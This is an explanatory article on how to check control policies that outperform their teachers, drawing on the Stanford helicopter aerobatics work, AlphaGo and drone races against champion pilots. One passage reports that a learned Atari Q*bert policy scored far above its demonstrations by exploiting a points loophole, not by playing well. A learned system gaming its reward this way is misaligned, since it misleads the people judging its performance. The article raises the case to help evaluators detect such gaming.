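# Checking control policies that outperform the experts who demonstrated them

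## What it means for a policy to outperform its teacher

A control policy is a rule for choosing a system's next action from what it observes. Today the rule is usually a neural network, and engineers call it a controller when it runs a machine. Many policies start by learning to imitate a human, such as a pilot flying a manoeuvre or a Go player choosing a move. Some end up better at the task than the people they learned from, or better than the methods they replace, which makes them awkward to check. An instructor normally judges a student's move by whether the instructor would have done the same. Once the student flies better than the instructor, an unfamiliar move may be a mistake or the source of the improvement, and the instructor cannot tell which by looking.

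In the example of learning to drive, the *expert* is an experienced driver, and a *demonstration* is a recording of the expert driving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a demonstration as a sequence of state-action pairs, which here record what the road looked like at each moment and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. Keeping the car in its lane is an example of *feedback control*. The driver notices a drift to the left, steers right, then checks and corrects again. A controller does the same from sensor readings, in some machines thousands of times a second. A *simulator* is a computer model of the car and the road, where a learner can crash without doing any damage. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the *reward*. A reward for driving might add points for speed and subtract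 them for collisions. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng chose driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to write down, because a driver balances several goals at once and could hardly say how much weight each one gets.

### Ways of passing the teacher

The simplest way for a policy to outperform its teacher is to cancel out the teacher's mistakes. A pilot who flies a loop five times is aiming for the same path each time but makes small mistakes, usually in different places. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* describes an algorithm that estimates the intended path from a few of these flights. An autonomous helicopter that followed the estimated path flew better than the pilot had.

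Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this cancelling succeeds. They trained neural networks to predict the next move in human chess games, each using only games by players up to a certain rating. In their analysis, a network that reproduces its data faithfully cannot outperform the best player in it, because its moves are a blend of everyone's, blunders included. To do better, the network has to favour the move it gives the highest probability. Suppose six players in ten find the right move and the other four each blunder in a different way. A network that always plays the most common move avoids all these blunders, while a faithful copy blunders four times in ten. When set to favour their most likely moves, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass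 those players. Its data was less varied, and Zhang and colleagues think this is the reason, since errors that are too alike do not cancel. They also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a network has found solutions a human expert could not have devised.

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned first to imitate human experts and then to win. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then trained it further through *self-play*, in which a policy improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the purely imitative one. However, the full program, which also searches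 ahead through possible continuations, played better when the imitative network suggested the moves. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves to explore. The self-play network was instead useful as the basis for judging who was winning. AlphaGo's gain therefore came from several sources, including the human games.

Other policies have no human teacher. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started with only random moves and the rules of the game. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For physical tasks, policies can practice in a simulator. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used one in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement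 learning* to train a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma inside a fusion device. Most racing drones learn in simulators too. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the drones learned to fly with agility even though they were rewarded for winning the race, with nothing extra for flying fast. In such cases, the "teacher" is the person or method the policy would replace.

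### Copying the actions and learning the goal

A policy that only copies an expert is trained to match that expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call it a common confusion to expect more, since the learner is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". A learner can outperform the expert if it infers the expert's goal from behaviour and then pursues that goal by reinforcement learning. Inferring the goal, in the form of a reward, is called inverse reinforcement learning.

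Abbeel and Ng assumed that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and collisions. Write μ(π) for the amount of each feature that a policy π accumulates on average, with later moments counting for less, and w for the unknown weights. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = w · μ(π).

If the learner accumulates every feature in the same amounts as the expert, the two have the same value whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do no worse than the expert, but also no better, as Syed and Schapire objected in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

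Their alternative is a game between two players. The learner picks a policy ψ, and an adversary picks the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert:

v\* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(expert)].

The designer declares in advance which features are good and which are bad, and the adversary must choose weights that agree, so it cannot, for instance, reward collisions. The value v\* is never negative, and when it is positive, the learner beats the expert under every set of weights the designer allows.

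Syed and Schapire tried this on a simulated three-lane highway. A fast expert who was indifferent to collisions had 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game-theoretic learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. They then supplied an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. The learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing, as it did with no expert at all. The improvement over this expert evidently came from the designer's labels of good and bad, with no visible contribution from the demonstrations. Mathematically, if the designer leaves open whether each feature is good or bad, v\* falls to zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that this family of methods loses even the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert if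 the true goal lies outside the set that the designer allowed for.

Rankings can replace the designer's labels. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations ranked from worst to best to train a network to assign more total reward to the better ones. The ranking matters because demonstrations alone don't determine the goal, since a reward of zero for everything would make any behaviour optimal. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, policies trained by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

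Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then did without a human ranking. They copied the demonstrator, mixed more and more random actions into the copy, and assumed that each noisier version was worse. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The same paper proves a condition under which the learner is sure to pass the demonstrator:

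best possible score − demonstrator's score > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

The left side is the room for improvement that the demonstrator leaves. On the right, ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the inferred reward for any single situation, ε_Φ measures how far the learner's behaviour still is from the ideal, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much each later step counts. At γ = 0.99, the error in the reward is multiplied by 200. A learner may outperform its teacher without meeting the condition, but the guarantee is easier to get when the teacher is worse. The demonstrators in these experiments were half-trained programs, so the results give little evidence about whether a learner could outperform a champion this way. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that its method outperforms the expert partly because its training favours novelty, and the method assumes a task where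 seeking novelty helps.

### How firm "outperforms" is

The word covers claims of very different strength.

- **Go:** the claim is settled, since AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0.
- **Chess:** this is settled too, since DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a thousand-game match against Stockfish, an engine already well beyond any human player.
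- **Helicopter aerobatics:** the comparison is with one pilot's recorded demonstrations, which is a narrower thing than the best flying a human could do.
- **Drone racing, 2023:** Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, won 15 of 25 races against three champions with their drone Swift, a margin that two equal racers would produce about one time in five, though Swift also set the fastest race time.
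- **Drone racing, 2026:** Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report a best three-lap time of 16.065 seconds against 17.109, but for a single champion, who flew by video while a motion-capture system tracked the drones for the policy.
- **Plasma control:** Degrave and colleagues call conventional controllers "usually effective" and claim a wide range of plasma shapes for less design effort, which is different from holding a given shape better.
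- **Chip floorplanning:** researchers still dispute whether a learned method for arranging the blocks of a chip beats human designers and older software.

### What the expert can still judge

The AlphaGo Zero experiments show that once a policy outperforms experts, they can no longer judge its strength by how often it agrees with them. Silver and colleagues compared the self-taught network with one of the same design trained to predict human moves. The second network predicted those moves more accurately, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within the first 24 hours of training. A professional who favored the player whose moves most resembled their own would have chosen the weaker one.

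Experts can still judge a policy in ways that don't require knowing the best action. They can see who won, time a performance, and compare two performances that they could not match themselves. They can also say what must never happen and stop the machine when it does.

A policy can also score well without doing what people wanted. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the policy trained by Brown and colleagues averaged about 22,500 points, against 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. Someone who saw only the score could mistake this for skillful play, and would have to watch the game to find out otherwise.

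A policy's average performance, its worst-case safety and whether anyone understands it are separate questions, and evidence about one can mislead testers about another. Measuring average performance takes many trials under equal conditions, but those trials may include few or none of the rare situations that matter for safety. Kaufmann and colleagues note that human pilots can keep flying after a full-speed collision if the drone still works, and that they cope with changed lighting. Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, and its vision could fail if the track looked different. In the simulated four-drone races of Geles and colleagues, the policies with the fastest average lap had learned to fly alone, and they failed to finish most races.

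Matching the experts perfectly in ordinary play does not rule out a bad worst case. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) adapts a proof from earlier work to show that learned policies can visit exactly the same situations as the experts, equally often, and a player can still gain a lot by departing from the usual line of play. This gain grows in proportion to the effective length of the game. It is possible because the record of normal play does not show how the policies respond off the usual path.

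Understanding a policy requires another kind of evidence that good results do not provide, such as an explanation that correctly predicts what the policy will do next. Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift and had all its flight data, but they only hypothesize that it turns more tightly than human pilots because it plans further ahead.

Someone checking such a policy would first trace where the improvement comes from, as the helicopter work does well, because the source of a gain suggests where it might run out. The next step is to measure the policy against the expert, as in drone racing, and to ask whether the older method got a fair chance, which is the question that divides the chip designers. A policy from a simulator must then be shown to work on the real machine, as the plasma controller was. Testers look for situations in which the policy fails, and some have been found for Go programs.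 Engineers set limits that hold whatever the policy does, and hand over control in stages, as they have with fighter aircraft and data-centre cooling. Experts can study the policy's choices at any point, but deciding whether to adopt them, as Go players had to after AlphaGo, is the last step.

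## Tracing where the improvement comes from in helicopter aerobatics

When a policy flies better than the pilot who taught it, the improvement may come from combining several demonstrations, quicker corrections, a better sensor or something an engineer added by hand. Knowing the source helps a tester decide where to look for failures. For example, a policy that improves by averaging out the pilot's mistakes will still repeat any mistake the pilot makes every time, and a policy that relies on a better sensor will fly worse if that sensor degrades.

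Between 2003 and 2008, a team at Stanford University taught model helicopters to fly aerobatics, and its work is unusually easy to trace. The policy consisted of a path to follow, a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls, and a controller that used the model to stay on the path, rather than a single neural network. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes how the team built each part. The helicopters were competition models about 1.4 m long and weighed about 5 kg. Stanford University lists Garett Oku, an expert radio-control pilot, as the project's pilot from November 2006.

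### Why the team did not copy the pilot's controls

A helicopter is unstable, so it crashes without constant correction. In *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), Abbeel compares flying one to balancing a long pole on the palm of the hand. Replaying the pilot's stick movements does not work, because the wind differs from flight to flight and the helicopter gets lighter as it burns fuel.

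Copying the pilot's reaction to each situation is more promising, but it has failed too. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary on the Stanford work, describes an early attempt to train policies to fly a small plane this way. The policies failed badly whenever a disturbance put the plane in a situation missing from the training flights. The policies contained no information about how the plane worked or what the pilot was trying to do.

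The Stanford team first wrote the flight paths by hand. With these, the helicopter flew flips and rolls at a novice's level but repeatedly failed at the *tic-toc*, in which it points its tail at the ground and swings from side to side like an upside-down pendulum. Handwritten paths tend to be physically impossible to fly. The one for the flip kept the helicopter at a fixed point in the air as it turned over, but a real helicopter drops partway through a flip because its rotor then pushes sideways and cannot hold it up.

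A path recorded from a real flight is one the helicopter can fly. But a pilot attempting a flip on the spot usually drifts, and a controller that follows the recording will drift in the same way. The team therefore combined several recordings to estimate the path the pilot had meant to fly.

### Recovering the intended path

The work began with 20 minutes of ordinary flight data. The pilot moved each control back and forth while the computer logged the helicopter's motion 100 times a second. The team used this data to build a baseline model, a set of equations that predict the helicopter's acceleration from its current motion and the four control inputs. This crude model left out the air that the rotor sets in motion, and its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity) in some violent manoeuvres.

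The pilot then flew the manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept the best flights, typically about five. This human selection is a small source of improvement.

The algorithm treats the intended path as hidden and each flight as an imperfect observation of it. Two equations express this:

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + β(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

Here z(t) is the intended state at step t, meaning the helicopter's position, speed, orientation and controls. The baseline model is f, and β(t) corrects errors that f makes consistently at that point of the manoeuvre. The first equation therefore keeps the path close to one the helicopter can fly. In the second equation, y(j) is the j-th measurement from one of the pilot's flights, τ(j) is the point on the intended path the pilot had reached by then, and d(j) is how far the flight had slowly drifted.

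The timing term τ matters because the pilot never flies a manoeuvre at exactly the same pace twice. Suppose he means to climb to 10 m and come down again. On flight A he is a second early and goes 1 m too high. On flight B he is a second late and stops 1 m too low. These are the heights in metres:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended path | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
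| Flight A | 0 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Plain average of A and B | 0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Average after alignment | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average peaks at only 5.5 m, which is worse than either flight. Shifting A one second later and B one second earlier lines up the two peaks, and the errors in height then cancel. But if the pilot had gone 1 m too high on both flights, the aligned average would also peak at 11 m.

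Real flights speed up and slow down, so the algorithm has to stretch and compress time instead of shifting it. It gives the intended path twice as many steps as an average flight and lets each flight advance through them one, two or three at a time. A flight's pace can therefore range from half to one and a half times the usual pace.

The path and the timing are both unknown, but each is easy to estimate if you already have the other. *Expectation-maximisation* is a standard method for such problems, and the team used a version of it that alternates between the two:

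1. Start with a guess at the timing, by stretching every flight evenly to the same length.
2. Estimate the path with a *Kalman smoother*. This combines the measurements with the model's predictions and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. It passes forwards and then backwards through the data, so that each point of the path draws on the whole of every flight.
3. Re-estimate how noisy the measurements and the model are.
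4. Match each flight to the new path by *dynamic time warping*, a method from speech recognition for lining up two recordings that run at different speeds.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

The procedure is approximate and may not find the best possible answer, though Abbeel and colleagues say it worked very well in their experiments.

The team also gave the algorithm the kind of advice an instructor gives a novice, which was to keep flips, rolls and tic-tocs in one place and loops in a single vertical plane. The algorithm treated each piece of advice as another noisy observation, since no helicopter can flip perfectly on the spot. Some of the improvement in the path therefore came from this advice, but the recordings also contributed. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, the loops in the recovered path are rounder and more consistent than those the pilot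 flew, although nobody had told the algorithm that loops should be round.

### Staying on the path

Once the flights were aligned, the team could see where the baseline model went wrong. During the first 40 seconds of an airshow routine, its errors in vertical acceleration were about 1 to 2 g, and they came at the same points of the routine in every flight. The team therefore built a separate local model for each moment t of the manoeuvre, giving data from another moment t′ the weight

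W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²),

where σ was between one and two seconds. With σ at one second, data recorded a second away counts for 37% as much as data from the moment itself, and data from two seconds away for about 2%. The local models work because the helicopter passes through roughly the same motion, in roughly the same disturbed air, each time it reaches a given point. They describe the helicopter only near this one path.

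The controller's reward subtracts points for straying from the path and for changing the controls abruptly. If the model were linear and the penalties were squares of the errors, the best policy would be a *linear quadratic regulator*, a rule that makes each correction proportional to the errors. A helicopter is far from linear, so the computer approximates it as linear around its expected motion, works out the rule, uses it to predict the motion again, and repeats.

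The approximation gets worse as the helicopter strays from its expected motion, so the computer also re-plans in flight. Twenty times a second, it works out the best controls for the next two seconds from the helicopter's current state. For the penalty beyond those two seconds, it uses an estimate made before the flight. This is called *receding-horizon* control because the two-second window keeps moving forward. If the calculation has not settled after three rounds, the computer uses the rules it prepared before take-off.

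The team also had to choose weights that set how heavily each kind of error was penalised. It tried Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning method, which infers the weights from the expert's behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control* reports that the weights from the early rounds tended to be dangerous on a real helicopter. The team instead adjusted the weights by hand, finding the error that differed most between the computer's flights and the pilot's, then changing the penalty for it. With the recovered paths, a wide range of weights worked well, so their choice probably explains little of the improvement.

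### What each part contributed

Every handwritten path for the tic-toc had failed, but the helicopter flew the manoeuvre on the first attempt with a recovered path. It also performed complete airshows, moving from one manoeuvre to the next without stopping to hover. In rolls on the spot, the standard deviation of its position was about 2.3 m, compared with 4.6 m for the team's earlier controller.

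The team changed several things at once, so the recovered path may not explain the whole difference. The new controller also used local models, re-planned in flight and sent commands 20 times a second instead of 10. To separate these effects, someone would have to change one part at a time and fly the same manoeuvre again.

The team tested how much the re-planning contributed. On a calm day, the helicopter flew the second of its two airshow routines with planning windows of two seconds, one second and zero, where zero means using only the rules set before take-off. It completed the routine every time, but its penalties were significantly larger with the shorter windows. Re-planning mattered more in winds of around 20 miles an hour, when the helicopter completed manoeuvres that were impossible without re-planning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to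 turn 90 degrees to get back.

Another comparison shows how much the helicopter gained from its own practice. On its first attempt at the first airshow routine, Airshow 1, its root-mean-square error (a kind of average in which large errors count more) was 3.29 m from the target path. After the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to the model, the error fell to 1.75 m. The target path stayed the same and the pilot gave no more demonstrations, so nearly half of the original error had come from the model. Practice helps because the computer flies so consistently that each flight produces more data from exactly the region where the model has to be accurate.

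Some of the team's other manoeuvres did not depend on combining demonstrations, which makes them useful for comparison. In a *funnel*, the helicopter tilts steeply and flies sideways around a circle, with its tail or its nose towards the centre. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues wrote the path for this manoeuvre by hand, as a circle with a radius of 5 m. Their helicopter flew twelve circuits with an error of 1.5 m, and they say expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. The path contained no hidden expert skill, so the advantage must have come from steady, tireless correction.

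The engineers contributed more to the *chaos* manoeuvre, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning about its own rotor axis at about 320 degrees a second. The pilot had demonstrated only the flips, and the engineers added the spin. The team's usual method could not handle such fast rotation because, at 20 commands a second, the body turns 16 degrees between commands, so a push that starts out forwards ends up partly sideways. The engineers redesigned the controller to steer the disc swept by the rotor, regardless of where the nose was pointing, and rotated each command by half the turn expected before the next one.

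In the emergency landings, the best approach speed differed for the pilot and the helicopter because they were good at sensing different things. After an engine failure, a skilled pilot can land by *autorotation*, letting the air rushing past during the descent keep the rotor turning and then using the rotor's stored energy to slow down just above the ground. The team started from the pilot's best landing but deliberately slowed it down. The pilot preferred to come in fast and time the final pull-up precisely, because he could judge height better than the helicopter's sensors could. The helicopter could measure its rotor speed better than he could, so it didn't need the extra forward speed as a reserve, and a slower approach was safer for it. It made 25 such landings without damage, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. During these landings, the engine was idling and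 disconnected from the rotor, not switched off.

### Testing the claim that it outperformed the pilot

Abbeel and colleagues report that the pilot, Oku, agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. He also told a newspaper that the helicopter flew more smoothly and consistently than he could (Oremus, 2008, *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*).

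His opinion deserves some weight because the algorithm was estimating what he had intended, and only he could say whether it had got this right. He had also started out doubtful, and told ABC7 News that in the back of his mind he had thought "it's impossible". However, he was the team's pilot and built its helicopters, so he was judging a project in which he had a large part. *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, an earlier summary of the work by Coates, Abbeel and Ng, also names the team's own pilot as the person who judged whether the helicopter matched or exceeded him. Scores from several aerobatics judges who didn't know whether he or the algorithm was flying would have been much stronger evidence.

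Eric Feron of Georgia Tech, an outside expert, said in the university's announcement that the helicopter's range of manoeuvres was "by far the largest" in the field. He was comparing it with other autonomous helicopters, so his comment doesn't establish how it compares with human pilots.

The way performance was measured also gives the computer an advantage. According to the university's announcement, the team could not write down what "flying well" meant, so it defined it as whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow. Nobody can fly better than the expert by that definition. The claim makes sense only if flights are judged against the path the pilot was trying to fly, which the team's algorithm had estimated. The controller was designed to stay close to that estimated path and the pilot had never seen it, so he would probably have lost this comparison even if the estimate had been slightly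 wrong. The plots show the computer following the path more consistently than he did, but Abbeel and colleagues give no figure for his error to compare with the controller's 1.75 m.

Standards that don't depend on the algorithm are more convincing. Pilots already agree that a flip should stay in place and that a funnel should pass through the same points on every circuit. By these standards, there is fairly good evidence that the computer is more consistent than a pilot. There is less evidence that it would win an aerobatics competition, where judges may care about other things.

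The simulator's results provide almost no evidence about whether the helicopter outperformed the pilot. The controller scored nearly perfectly in simulation, but the team had fitted the simulator's local models to make the target path flyable, and the real helicopter's first airshow had an error of 3.29 m. In the team's earlier work, a controller that could flip indefinitely in simulation oscillated on the real helicopter. The pilot's flips had no such oscillation, so the team increased the penalty for sudden control changes until the controller's flips had none either. The pilot's recordings were still a useful check on a controller that later flew better than he did.

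### Where these sources point to failure

If the pilot always enters a loop too low, the recovered loop will also start too low unless someone adds advice to correct it. Incorrect advice would also distort the path. Watching how closely the helicopter follows the path cannot reveal these errors, so a tester should ask other experts to examine the recovered path before anyone flies it.

The local models are accurate only close to the demonstrated flight, so a tester should also push the helicopter away from it. With the team's earlier funnel controllers, the helicopter's heading was often wrong by 20 to 40 degrees before the engineers added a term to correct errors that build up over time. Heading errors that large made the linear approximation so inaccurate that the controllers often failed completely. Re-planning in flight reduces this danger but does not remove it.

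The advantage in consistency depends on knowing where the helicopter is. During aerobatics, cameras on the ground tracked its position, and it could not sense the wind. Oremus describes a day when shifting clouds made the tracking camera lose sight of the helicopter. The computer beeped, the researchers took back control, and the helicopter landed safely.

The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on an ordinary radio transmitter, so the pilot could take over with the sticks simply by letting go. The commands entered the transmitter through a port that hobbyists normally use for training beginners. The computer also added an offset to one of its signals, too small to affect the flight, so that the team could always tell whether the pilot or the computer was in control. The ground equipment could not detect the position of the pilot's sticks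 while the computer was flying.

This arrangement relies on a person who can rescue the helicopter mid-manoeuvre. The team had one, because the policy's teacher could fly nearly everything the policy could. The protection would be weaker for a policy that flew in ways no human could recover from.

Abbeel and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee for the complete system. The standard theory covers certain errors in the controller's response but does not specifically address changes in the helicopter's mass, its engine or the density of the air. They judge the system "nearly as reliable as a human pilot" for most manoeuvres, based on many successful flights and extensive simulation. They add that a record of successful flights is also the only guarantee anyone has for a human pilot.

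The leading racing drones in learned agile flight in 2025 and 2026 were trained by reinforcement learning in simulators, so there is no pilot's path to infer. To trace the source of their skill, a tester has to examine the simulator, the reward and the opponents they trained against. Unlike an airshow, a race is timed, so comparing the drone with a human no longer depends on the teacher's opinion.

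## Measuring the policy against the expert in drone racing

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots wear goggles showing live video from the drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. Times and finishing order are objective, but evaluators still have to decide what to compare. A fair test needs a measure that matches what people want from the policy, drones of equal performance, similar information for both sides, and enough races to rule out luck. If the policy will share its airspace, the test also needs other competitors. Between 2022 and 2026, learned policies raced champion pilots in four contests that met these conditions to different degrees.

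### The contests

The University of Zurich's Swift raced in its makers' laboratory, on a 75-metre track designed by an outside pilot. It won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Kaufmann and colleagues gave the pilots a week of practice and matched the drones in weight, shape and propulsion. They attributed four of Swift's ten losses to collisions with the opponent, four to collisions with a gate and two to slower flying. These reasons are more useful for improving Swift than the number of wins.

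At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers, rather than the researchers, built the drones and laid out the gates. They also banned motion capture, in which cameras around the hall track each drone's position. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. A team from Delft University of Technology won the knockout tournament against three human pilots, whom TU Delft describes as former world champions. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes this as the first time an AI-controlled drone had beaten a human pilot in an international racing competition.

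The heat-by-heat results are less clear-cut than the headline, because no heat has a published time for both the Delft drone and a human. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) lists the drone's times for two laps of eleven gates as 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, but gives no finishing time for either opponent. A team member told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) that the drone crossed the line first in the final, but the published results give no time for either side in that heat. The best comparison comes from a later heat, in which the beaten semi-finalist, Killian Rousseau, took 19.71 seconds. The drone was probably faster by a wide margin, though a pilot in a knockout has good reason to fly carefully once the opponent has crashed.

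In the next contest, in January 2026, the human world champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine match that went to the last race (DroneLife, 2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Kim's win does not overturn the 2025 result, because the team, the policy and the pilot were all different.

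Later in 2026, Geles and colleagues reported races in which Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion, flew against one or three of their drones. Each race was three laps, or 21 gates. The researchers also timed each side flying the track alone.

| Format | Who flew | Flights | Average share of the race completed | Best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Policy | 13 | 100% | 16.065 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.109 s |
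| One drone against Schaepper | Policy | 5 | 100% | 16.280 s |
| One drone against Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 17.087 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Policy | 12 | 92% | 16.639 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 25.776 s |

A drone won each of the nine races against Schaepper. The completion figures measure how far each flight got, not how many flights finished. Schaepper's 53% means he passed 56 of a possible 105 gates over five races. He missed the other 49, and he could miss at most 21 in one race, so he must have failed to finish at least three of the five. By the same reasoning, he failed to finish at least two of the four races against three drones.

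### Equal drones, unequal information

All the drones in these races were the same 220-gram model, but the policy and Schaepper did not have the same information. A motion-capture system with 42 cameras measured the drones' positions up to 400 times a second, while Schaepper flew by video. The policy also received the relative position and speed of every competitor, including any outside the view of a forward-facing camera, whereas Schaepper could not see a drone coming up behind him. Kaufmann and colleagues, from the same university, had earlier called comparisons that rely on motion capture unfair to humans for this reason. During training, Geles and colleagues added noise to the measurements and sometimes hid opponents from the policy, but the information was still unequal. They name vision-based flight as future work.

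Swift raced on more nearly equal terms because it carried its own sensors. It still had the advantage of an inertial sensor, since a pilot standing on the ground cannot feel the drone accelerate. It also responded in 40 milliseconds, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. But its camera delivered only 30 images a second, compared with 120 for the pilots' cameras. DroneDJ (2026) writes that the drones in the January race had to see the world almost exactly as a human pilot does. That is a fair description of the camera, but those drones also had inertial sensors.

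A hidden difference at the start can also decide the result. Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average because it reacted faster to the signal. Geles and colleagues removed most of this advantage by delaying their drones' start by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds. However, their drones started from a hover, while Schaepper preferred to launch from a podium so he did not have to hold the drone steady during the countdown.

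The policy's best solo race took 16.065 seconds, 1.04 seconds less than Schaepper's 17.109, and its best first lap was 1.09 seconds faster than his. These times may come from different flights, but they suggest that the policy gained nearly all of its advantage in the first lap and almost none in the other two. In laps timed from the first gate with the drone already at speed, the policy's best was 5.10 seconds and Schaepper's was 5.19. The solo result is therefore good evidence that the policy starts faster, but weak evidence that it flies faster after the start.

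Geles and colleagues take the close flying laps as a sign that the two sides were evenly matched, so that any difference in the shared races must come from how each handled competition. But the start could also explain part of the difference. Schaepper told them that falling behind early forces a pilot to take riskier lines to catch up, which makes a crash more likely. A drone that gains a second in the first lap puts him in that position. Racing again with both sides launching from a podium would show how much of the difference in completion depends on the start.

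### How many races are enough

Equally good racers sometimes get lopsided results by chance, so a tester should ask how often chance alone would produce a result as good as the policy's. If the policy and Schaepper were equally good, the policy would win all five one-on-one races once in 32 attempts, so the five wins are fairly strong evidence that the policy was better. The four races against three drones add little, because even if all four competitors were equally good, one of the drones would win every time in about 32% of such four-race sets.

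The other contests are weaker evidence than their headlines suggest. Swift won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 79% for its true winning rate. If the true rate were 60%, it would take about 150 races to have an 80% chance of showing that Swift wins more than half the time. The Delft drone won three heats in a row, but so does the winner of any knockout with eight entrants. Kim won 5–4, the narrowest possible margin over nine races.

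Crashes need more trials still, because a reliable policy produces so few of them. Suppose each flight has the same chance p of failing. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When a policy completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, n straight successes would occur less than one time in twenty.

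| Flights without failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | The Delft drone after a sensor fix |
| 5 | 45% | The Zurich policy, one-on-one |
| 10 | 26% | Schaepper alone |
| 13 | 21% | The Zurich policy alone |
| 25 | 11% | The Stanford helicopter's emergency landings |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | None of these contests |

The policy's 13 clean solo flights are thus consistent with a crash rate of one in five races, and they do not show that it was safer than Schaepper when flying alone, since he also never crashed solo. In the Delft example, hard turns had overloaded the drone's accelerometer and caused two crashes, so the team wrote a correction that replaced the bad readings with predictions from a model of the drone. Bahnam and colleagues report a 100% success rate with the correction, which sounds conclusive but comes from only three flights. They also have a good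 physical explanation of why the correction works, which is better evidence than the flights.

Showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 races takes 2,995 races without a failure. At 16 seconds each, that is about 13 hours of flight, not counting battery changes. Even a policy that crashes once in 10,000 races would have about a one-in-four chance of crashing at least once during the test. After a failure, the simple formula no longer applies and the upper bound on the failure rate rises. The most reliable Delft network completed 38 of 43 flights, a failure rate of 12% with an upper bound of 23%.

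These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the policy and conditions stay the same. Real contests often break both assumptions. The Delft team used one network in the quarter-final and a faster one, retrained from it, in the semi-final and final. Its members told ESA that they adjusted the network between runs. That is sensible in a competition, but it means the heats test several policies a few times each. In Zurich, the 12 drone flights against Schaepper came from four races, and two of the drones collided with each other, so counting the flights as 12 independent trials would exaggerate the evidence.

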